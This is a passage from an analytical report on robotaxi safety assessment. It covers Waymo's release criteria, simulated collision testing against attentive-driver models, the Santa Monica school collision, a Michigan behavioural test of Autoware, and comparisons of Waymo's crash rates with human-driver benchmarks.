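The board also decides how to deploy a release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog from the ODD, send the software to part of the fleet first, set a maximum mileage, or allow more miles in one city than another. If Waymo predicts 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, for example, a fleet limited to 2 million miles a week should have one about every five weeks. If the actual rate is three times the prediction, the limit keeps the number of crashes down while Waymo discovers the error. The limit does not reduce the risk to a person crossing in front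 of a particular car, which depends on how that car drives.

### A child behind a parked van

The hazard of a child stepping into the road from behind a parked van illustrates how the criteria fit together. The details are invented, but the steps follow Waymo's published procedure.

During the hazard analysis, engineers identify the area hidden by the parked van. They estimate how often a child might step out from behind it and assume the worst plausible injury. The risk is above the target, so they must reduce it. A higher sensor might see over the van, and the planner could slow the car wherever parked vehicles hide the kerb. Favarò and colleagues mention this kind of speed limit in the 2023 paper.

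Criterion 3 makes the speed limit a written requirement with its own test. Under criterion 4, Waymo runs a group of scenarios in which a child appears and compares the car with its model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls this model simplistic because it covers only the response after the conflict is visible. A good human driver might already have slowed down because children were playing nearby. The comparison could miss that difference, so the separate speed requirement matters.

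The results also feed into the predicted crash rate, the review of vulnerable road users and the high-severity assessment. If the car still hits the child in a few scenarios and Waymo rates the remaining risk above "very low", the risk becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. As written, criterion 11 requires staff to review and approve all escalated issues and resolve them on time, but it doesn't require them all to be closed by the day of release.

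The method owners report all this to the steering committee, and the Safety Board decides. It could reject the release, exclude certain streets or approve a small rollout. If cars in service then have more near misses beside parked vans than Waymo predicted, the field safety team can restrict or suspend the service.

### What the outside auditors checked

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies and checked through interviews that staff followed them. For remote assistance, they examined training and practice and spent several days watching operations. Waymo (2024) had reported in December 2024 that TÜV SÜD had also reviewed Waymo's programme for working with emergency services.

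According to Waymo, both programmes followed best practices from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and the safety case programme also satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard for structured safety arguments. This is good evidence that Waymo uses the safety case in its daily work and did not just write it once for regulators.

The audit reviewed Waymo's processes, according to Waymo, and did not certify that the cars drive safely. Waymo mentions no independent test of the software or its release thresholds. ISO 15026-2 defines the structure of a safety argument but sets no requirements for the quality of its contents (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022, introduction), so a weak argument in the right format could comply. The consortium's guidance may require more, but an auditor who applied it to Waymo's procedures would still not have checked whether, for example, the predicted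 crash rate was right.

### Private thresholds and a private case

The 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues gives no numerical targets. In the high-severity criterion, for example, the frequency at which a type of situation gets priority is written as ">X%". Outsiders can therefore learn that Waymo compares its cars with a benchmark, but not how far below that benchmark a release may fall and still go ahead.

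Waymo says industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of what to measure. It sets its targets before each review, so managers can't simply lower them after a disappointing result. This safeguard is limited because the Safety Board approves both the targets and the release.

The full safety case isn't public either. When Waymo published its 2023 framework, a spokesperson said companies typically share the arguments and evidence with regulators because this material often contains sensitive business information, according to The Verge Today. That is a fair reason to withhold test data and software details, but a less convincing one for withholding the thresholds, since a competitor would gain little from knowing Waymo's maximum acceptable rate of strandings.

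### What an average can hide

Suppose a fleet has 8 injury crashes a month where comparable human drivers would have had 40. A software update then introduces a defect that causes 2 more a month. The new total of 10 is still 75 percent below the human figure, and the increase might go unnoticed because monthly numbers vary that much by chance.

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have pressed this objection for several years. In their 2024 paper, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, they argue that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a test. Favarò and colleagues cite that paper and reply that there is no need to choose between overall statistics and single events, since Waymo uses both. Their criteria support this, since criterion 7 includes a review of individual traffic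 violations and criterion 10 starts from individual bugs.

But a company can examine single events and still decide that they don't justify stopping a release. If Waymo was still using the process from the 2025 paper in 2026, reviewers following it approved the return to freeways that ended with cars in a closed section of Route 101. The published criteria don't show whether the reviewers failed to foresee the problem or judged the remaining risk acceptable.

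### Koopman's alternative

Koopman (2025) says in *Quick Look at Redefining Safety* that absence of unreasonable risk amounts to "not dangerous enough to be recalled". A recall requires an identifiable defect. A fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might have poor judgement but no such defect, and it could still make a city's roads more dangerous if it replaced most of the older drivers.

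A lower overall death rate is not enough for him either. He imagines a fully automated United States in which annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child at a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. This deliberately extreme example shows that most people care about who gets hurt and how, not only the total.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which is a limit on overall risk. They widen "loss" to include harm to society, such as a delayed fire engine, and let "risk" cover patterns of losses as well as single ones. These definitions would cover the 74 cases San Francisco's fire department had reported of robotaxis interfering with its work. The narrower definition of harm in ISO 26262 could miss them, because nobody definitively showed that any of them had injured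 a person.

In his later essay, Koopman lists constraints that a robotaxi fleet should meet:

- It causes no more harm overall than comparable human drivers.
- It avoids crashes as well as a competent professional driver would.
- It doesn't shift risk onto pedestrians or any other group.
- It has no unresolved defects that would justify a recall.
- It obeys traffic law unless there is a good reason not to.
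- It does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence.
- It meets the industry's safety and security standards.
- It doesn't make the transport system as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from buses.

Waymo's criteria already cover much of this list, including defensive driving, traffic law and pedestrians. The clearest exception is the last item, which is also hard to attribute to one company. A reader of the essay objected that people would not otherwise have made some robotaxi trips, so the extra risk has to be weighed against the value of the trip.

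The main disagreement is over how to judge a release that does well on most measures and badly on one. Waymo's board can weigh the results together. Koopman would treat one failed constraint as unacceptable, however good the other results are, for much the same reason that a rulebook ranks rules instead of weighing them. Somebody would still have to set the thresholds, and he wants everyone with a stake in the outcome to have a say, which would slow agreement.

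Holding back a fleet that prevents many injuries but keeps blocking fire engines could also lead to more deaths, because it leaves more people exposed to human drivers. Koopman accepts that meeting the other constraints may mean saving fewer lives at first, and expects the totals to improve later. The harm would be smaller if a failed constraint led to a narrower ODD instead of a complete ban. For example, a fleet that can't recognise closed freeway lanes could stay off freeways and keep working on city streets.

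## Tests before launch: simulated collisions and a driving test in Michigan

A company has to judge a software release before that release has a crash record. Test driving alone isn't enough, since even California's minimum mileage provides almost no information about serious crashes. Developers therefore stage dangerous situations, a few on closed tracks and many more in simulation, and check how the software responds.

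Some simulated crashes come from replaying real drives without the test driver's intervention. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact Waymo's cars had on public roads and every contact that occurred in these simulations. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives the 2019 totals as 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles, 29 of them only in simulation. All 47 carried a low risk of injury, so they show little about how the car would handle a driver who runs a red light at high speed, and engineers have to construct situations like that themselves.

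### Building 13,000 conflicts

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its system's collision avoidance before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts.

Engineers first list combinations of road users, road layouts, signals and manoeuvres. They remove the combinations that fall outside the ODD or cannot lead to a conflict, and add complications such as a hidden pedestrian, a steep hill or a low sun. Then they compare the list with police crash databases and video from ordinary drivers' cars to see whether a type of crash is missing and how fast people drive in these situations.

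Waymo had test scenarios for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in Chandler. Engineers therefore added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

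Most scenarios began as sensor recordings from a test track. Staff can drive past each other at a safe distance, then change the positions or speeds in the recording to create a near-collision. Engineers build a scenario entirely in software when it would be too dangerous to stage or needs something the track lacks, such as a tram. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of which included a pedestrian or cyclist.

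### How much the scenarios cover

No set of test scenarios can include every combination of speed, lighting and vehicle shape, so Waymo picks representative cases. It also looks for scenarios in which some drivers would avoid a collision and others wouldn't, because only those are useful for telling good driving from bad. Engineers check the difficulty by giving a simulated human driver faster and slower reactions. If the collision rate in a group of scenarios hardly changes, they add more scenarios.

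To check the existing scenarios' coverage against road testing, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions from drives in which a test driver had taken over and the Waymo car had been responding to someone else's mistake. The scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25 percent. In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way.

Kusano and colleagues conclude that the set already covered most conflicts and that feedback from the road remains important. Both points are fair, but missing a quarter is a lot. Waymo added the missing scenarios, which closes the gap for those 106 events. A falling share of new events in later rounds of road testing would be better evidence of coverage, but the paper reports only one round.

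The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they happen. A person jumping from a truck counts as much as a car cutting in, although cars cut in far more often. The results can therefore show how well the software handles a type of conflict, but they can't predict how many crashes a fleet will have.

### Checking the simulator

In the simulator, Waymo runs the same perception, prediction and planning software as in the car. It delays each part to match a slow running time on the road (the 95th percentile), because otherwise the simulated car would react too quickly.

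Before each new driverless launch, staff recreate about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software version. They use soft dummies and let the car hit them if it doesn't stop in time. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real car at the same moment, so that the simulation does not overstate how well the car brakes.

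This is a sensible check, but it covers only part of what the simulator does. The dummies stand in for pedestrians and cyclists, while 52 percent of the scenarios involve a possible collision with another vehicle. Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software and found that the scores usually changed by less than 1.5 percent of the scenarios in a group. This shows that the simulator's results are consistent, but they could still be inaccurate.

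### A driver who never looks away

Some of the scenarios are nearly impossible to escape, so a collision count needs a baseline for comparison. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* described a simulated "reference agent" in 2020. By 2022 Waymo was using a model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. No real person drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes glances away from the road.

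NIEON has no fixed reaction time. People react sooner to a car that shoots out of a side street than to one that slowly drifts across the centre line, because the first becomes alarming at once. The model therefore measures how long the surprising event takes to unfold, which Waymo calls the ramp-up time, and calculates:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Waymo fits the line to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. Suppose, for illustration, that the intercept is 0.5 s and the slope is 0.6. The simulated driver then responds after 0.8 s to an event that unfolds in half a second, and after 2.3 s to one that takes 3 s. Lowering the intercept by 0.2 s makes the simulated driver respond faster in every scenario. At 25 mph, the car then travels over 2 metres less before braking starts.

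The intercept sets how hard the test is. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the car has to match a driver who reacts faster. The paper does not give the values, so outsiders can't tell how quickly an "attentive" driver is assumed to react.

### What counts as a pass

Waymo compares its car with NIEON on collisions of any kind and on collisions with a substantial risk of serious injury. Waymo counts the risk as substantial if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5 percent in a crash between vehicles, 1.5 percent for a child on foot, or 10 percent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

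To pass, the car must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, and also across all vehicle conflicts and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. It doesn't have to do as well in every scenario, which would be unreasonable because the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for NIEON and keeps the best result, while a real driver has to choose one. But within a group, good results in some scenarios can make up for bad ones in others. One group combines cars that turn left across the robotaxi's path with cars that turn right into it, so the group's total could hide a weakness with right-turning cars.

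The software for San Francisco and Phoenix passed in every group, but in one pedestrian group it had more simulated collisions than the previous release. Engineers found that the older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and changed nothing. They may well have been right, but the case shows that people still have to interpret the score.

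Scanlon and colleagues also tested NIEON on reconstructions of real fatal crashes from ten years in Chandler. In 16 conflicts that required an urgent response, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and removed 93 percent of the serious-injury risk, while NIEON avoided 10 and removed 84 percent. These are Waymo's own results from 2022, and the sample is small. More surprisingly, an always-attentive human, which NIEON represents, would also have prevented most of these deaths, so matching NIEON is a much harder test than matching the average driver.

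NIEON models only the emergency response to a conflict, a limitation Koopman criticises. As Scanlon and colleagues explain, it starts each scenario at the Waymo car's speed, so if the car was going too fast, the simulated human was too.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

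The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before it. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released these facts on 3 March.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON. If the figures are right, the impact with a human driver would have carried more than five times the energy. The NTSB confirms the initial speed and the braking but doesn't give an impact speed or assess the comparison with a human.

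If Waymo used NIEON as published, the comparison assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph. Koopman disputes that assumption in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), arguing that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the confusion of a school drop-off or avoided the street, and would not have needed an emergency stop. He also points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wants Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she came into view.

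A slightly lower initial speed could have helped more than a faster reaction. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the girl, and 17² − 6² = 253. A car that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her if it had started below √253, or about 16 mph. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, Waymo's car would probably not have hit her. This rough calculation relies on Waymo's rounded speeds and ignores the girl's own movement.

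In Waymo's defense, its car was going 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit, and many human drivers would have been going faster. Police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. These points don't settle whether 17 mph was suitable beside a queue of cars with children getting out. NHTSA opened an investigation into that question, including how the system is meant to behave near schools at drop-off times.

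### A model that can slow down early

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON. It simulates a driver who keeps updating expectations of what others will do and can brake, swerve or do both. Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The Santa Monica comparison lacked such a driver.

In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) tested the model in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car crosses into the lane, and a car turns right at a junction without giving way. They tuned the model on only the first two. In the third, its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 s of those of people in a driving simulator. All three situations involve one other vehicle and no pedestrians, so the published evidence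 does not yet extend to a school street.

The model also reproduces human failures. When the turning car didn't slow down at all, both the model and the human drivers often crashed. When Schumann and colleagues removed the gradual build-up of surprise that delays the model's response, it avoided every one of those crashes. The delay makes the model a better description of people, but a robotaxi that only matched the model would still have crashes that a quicker system could avoid.

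### A driving test for any car

Waymo chooses its own scenarios, benchmark and pass mark. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan published a two-part study of a test that an outside body could run without knowing how the software works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's design, which has two components.

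The Behavioral Competency Test, like a driving licence exam, checks separate skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For that skill, the researchers take 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and work out how hard the following car would have to brake in each possible situation. They leave out situations that need almost no response and those in which a collision is unavoidable. They choose cases from the rest, with more from the dangerous end, and run each three times. The car fails the skill if it collides in any run.

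A car that passes every case gets a certificate with a confidence level, which the study set at 95 percent. That level depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The assumption is reasonable if the car's braking response changes gradually from one case to the next, but software can fail abruptly when a small detail changes.

The second component, the Driving Intelligence Test, is meant to find problems that nobody thought to put in an exam. The car drives whole laps of a simulated town among other vehicles whose drivers sometimes make mistakes. To produce these mistakes, the researchers give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. They adjust the chances until the mix of crashes resembles real crash data. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.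 Because of the tuning, this close match isn't an independent prediction.

### Making rare events frequent

At three crashes per million miles, nearly all of the simulated driving would be uneventful. The researchers therefore use *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous events more common in the test and then gives each one less weight.

Suppose that another driver makes a reckless cut-in once in 10,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in 20 percent of those cut-ins. Its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000 encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about a million encounters to produce 20 crashes. If the test makes the cut-in happen once in 10 encounters, it produces 20 crashes in only 1,000. Each crash then gets a weight equal to the natural probability of the cut-in divided by its probability in the test:

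weight = 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

The estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. In the full test, the weight is the product of such ratios over every moment of the lap:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here n is the number of laps, wᵢ is the weight of lap i, and cᵢ is 1 if the lap ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The formula gives a crash rate per lap, which the researchers can convert to a rate per mile.

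To select which events to make more common, the software calculates a score at each moment for every nearby vehicle. For each manoeuvre the vehicle might make, it multiplies the natural probability by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, then adds up the results. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the others keep driving normally.

The estimate is unbiased as long as every event that could cause a crash has some chance of occurring in the test. But Liu and colleagues don't know how the tested car will respond to a manoeuvre, so they estimate the manoeuvre's danger from a model of human driving. If the car has a weakness that human drivers don't share, the test won't target it and may need many more laps to reveal it. The estimate is also unbiased only for the simulated town, so the weights can't correct for drivers there who behave unrealistically.

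### Six out of fourteen

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, a free, open-source driving system that researchers use widely. It passed 6 of 14 competencies. It handled cut-ins, car-following, traffic lights, pedestrians at crosswalks, vehicles drifting into its lane from the same direction and stopped vehicles that partly blocked the lane. It failed the other eight:

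| Failed competency | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
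| Making an unprotected left turn | 91 | 3% |

Under the strict pass rule, a 3 percent collision rate and a 79 percent one count as the same result, so a developer can learn much more from the percentages than from the score of six. Autoware passed on cut-ins but overreacted to them in 81 percent of runs, and braking too hard can cause a rear-end crash.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, about once every 330 miles. Liu and colleagues estimate that this is about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. During the laps, when another car edged into a small roundabout at a certain position, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. Its developers fixed that bug after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software didn't account for traffic lights.

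### Why the result does not transfer

The figure of 1,000 applies to Autoware on one simulated route. Liu and colleagues caution that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. A robotaxi company can also exclude roads that its cars handle badly, whereas the researchers sent Autoware through three roundabouts on every lap.

The test was also easier than real driving in one respect, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception and told it exactly where the other road users were. Autoware's 79 percent collision rate with pedestrians away from crosswalks therefore came from poor decisions rather than missed detections. A commercial system could plan far better than Autoware and still fail to detect someone, and this version of the test would not show that failure.

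A small trial on Michigan's Mcity test track suggests how much results can differ between systems. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases, which involved a dummy car turning left or a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk. Autoware had failed at handling both situations in simulation. Ten cases at about 20 mph are too few to certify any system, and the trial tested driver-assistance software in a privately sold car, not a Tesla robotaxi.

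A regulator could repeat this exam on a commercial robotaxi fairly easily, because the researchers attached only a GPS unit to the Tesla. The Driving Intelligence Test, which produces a crash rate, would be harder to impose because it needs either the company's software in the simulator or a way to feed virtual traffic into the car's system. Both would normally require the company's cooperation.

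## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

A fleet's crash record shows how well tests before launch predicted its driving. Waymo publishes the largest such record for a robotaxi fleet. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The figures cover 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) through June 2026.

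The comparison sets a count of Waymo's reported crashes against an estimate for human drivers, and most of the dispute is over how to make that estimate.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so the human rate it is compared with has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. For 2022, Waymo gives national figures of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure as the benchmark would make a robotaxi fleet look almost twice as bad as it is compared with human drivers.

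The comparison should also cover similar roads. Waymo's analysts use police records and traffic volumes from the counties where its cars drive, and leave out freeways. They then weight the human crash rate by where in each county Waymo drives most. For example, if human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is 3. If the robotaxis do three quarters of their driving downtown, the weighted benchmark is 5. A fleet with 1 injury crash per million miles is then 80 percent below the benchmark, instead of 67 percent below the unweighted average. Waymo (2025) introduced this weighting in March 2025, so its earlier releases aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

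NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report all of its own. Waymo's analysts therefore divide human drivers' police-reported injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. They don't adjust the rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes because they lack a good estimate of how many go unreported.

The choice of outcome matters because many robotaxi crashes are trivial. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Towing is a poor measure of severity because companies retrieve a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) counts 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed and 159 after which the other vehicle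 was towed. Injuries and deployed airbags are more comparable, although "any injury" covers both a sore neck and a death.

Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault. It therefore doesn't have to judge its own liability, and its total includes crashes in which a robotaxi brakes oddly and gets hit from behind.

### From 7 million to 271 million miles

In 2024, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison of the company's crash record over 7.1 million miles with human benchmarks. According to Jang's summary, Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the benchmarks.

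The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo then studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Liability claims depend on fault, so they measure something different from crash involvement. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. Its claim rates were 88 and 92 percent below those for human-driven vehicles in the same areas, and 86 and 90 percent below those for recent models with modern driver assistance. The injury figures are uncertain because they rest on only two claims. If human drivers would have had about 25, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 71 to 99 percent. This calculation treats claims as independent random events and the human rate as exact.

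Kusano and colleagues divided the crashes from 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving into 11 types. According to Waymo, injury crashes were 96 percent below the human benchmark at intersections, 92 percent below it for pedestrians, and 82 percent below it for cyclists and motorcyclists each.

The overall results have barely changed since then. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same percentage at 220 million. The release at 271.3 million miles gives these rates:

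| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The percentages imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and 3 serious crashes where they would have had 58. If the benchmarks are exact, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the reduction are about 79 to 85 percent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for serious ones. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, but these intervals don't account for errors in the benchmarks.

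### What the insurers' institute found

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote all of those studies. The strongest outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas.

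To account for unreported human crashes, the study removed minor crashes from Waymo's total rather than adding missing ones to the human total. Three researchers read Waymo's crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, including the doubtful ones. That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent).

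Teoh and colleagues believe their judgements were conservative, since police appeared in the records of only 68 percent of the crashes they considered reportable. But police also appeared in the records of 16 percent of the much larger group of crashes they considered not reportable. Applying these percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, not 64. Waymo's rate would then still be about 59 percent below the human rate.

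The study's funding and analysis were independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind. The study is a preprint. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

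### Two human rates for San Francisco

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark, particularly in San Francisco. The table compares the human injury-crash rates per million miles that Waymo uses with those that Teoh and colleagues use. The last column applies Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the IIHS figures.

| City | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues, corrected |
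|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

The correction explains almost the whole gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues' benchmark. Much of the remaining gap is probably there because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the city of San Francisco during their study. Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

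Waymo's choice is closer to the right comparison in principle, but it needs accurate estimates of how far people drive in each small area. If those estimates are too low for busy districts, the human crash rate there will be too high. In the IIHS data, human mileage in San Francisco and Phoenix changed sharply in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting.

Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco, counting every alleged injury, is 0.67, which is 47 percent lower than the uncorrected human rate of 1.27. Against Waymo's own benchmark, the reduction is 90 percent. The first comparison is deliberately unfair to Waymo, and its two rates cover different periods, but it suggests that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either benchmark, though the size of the reduction varies.

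Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day, which probably makes human drivers look safer by comparison. Human crash risk is higher at night, especially at weekends, according to *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study published by Waymo. In the IIHS data, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, which may mean that Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than humans do.

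The benchmarks also include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That makes them appropriate for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but they don't show whether Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person. A benchmark for that would need a reliable count of the miles such people drive, which nobody has.

### The crashes that remain

Jang's crash-type study examines the mix of crash types, which can be calculated without mileage, so it can cover companies that don't publish theirs. But it can't show who crashes more often, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

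Jang used a language model to classify company reports of automated-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024 and compared the 576 crashes without an onboard driver with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes, such as running into a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough to report. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46.

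The single-vehicle result is firmer. The language model matched the available structured data on crash type only 74 percent of the time, but its known errors made single-vehicle crashes look more common than they were. Jang couldn't measure its accuracy on turning crashes. A check that didn't use the model supported the result in some versions of the analysis but not others.

In rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. The human ratio is one to one. Sudden braking could also produce this ratio by making other drivers hit the robotaxi more often. But in the IIHS mileage data, Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent below the human rate. The interval runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher, so a large increase is unlikely.

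Front-to-rear crashes remain the largest category of Waymo's injury crashes, accounting for 88 of roughly 183 in its latest release. That is only 48 percent fewer than the human benchmark. Better driving by Waymo can prevent only some of these crashes, since the driver behind also has to stop.

Waymo's injury rate is low partly because about half of its cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for 42 percent of the difference in how often human and automated crashes cause an injury. They can't account for Waymo's low airbag rate, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

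Empty driving also affects the total number of crashes. At Waymo's reported injury rate, a robotaxi could drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. A robotaxi that drove one empty mile for every passenger mile would be well below that limit. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds traffic without removing a human driver.

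### How many miles a death rate needs

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that a fleet has had no deaths at all. If human drivers have *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, a fleet with the same rate would complete *n* miles without a death with probability

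P = e^(−rn)

To show a lower rate at 95 percent confidence, the fleet has to drive until P falls to 5 percent:

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

The US rate was about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, which gives 238 million miles.

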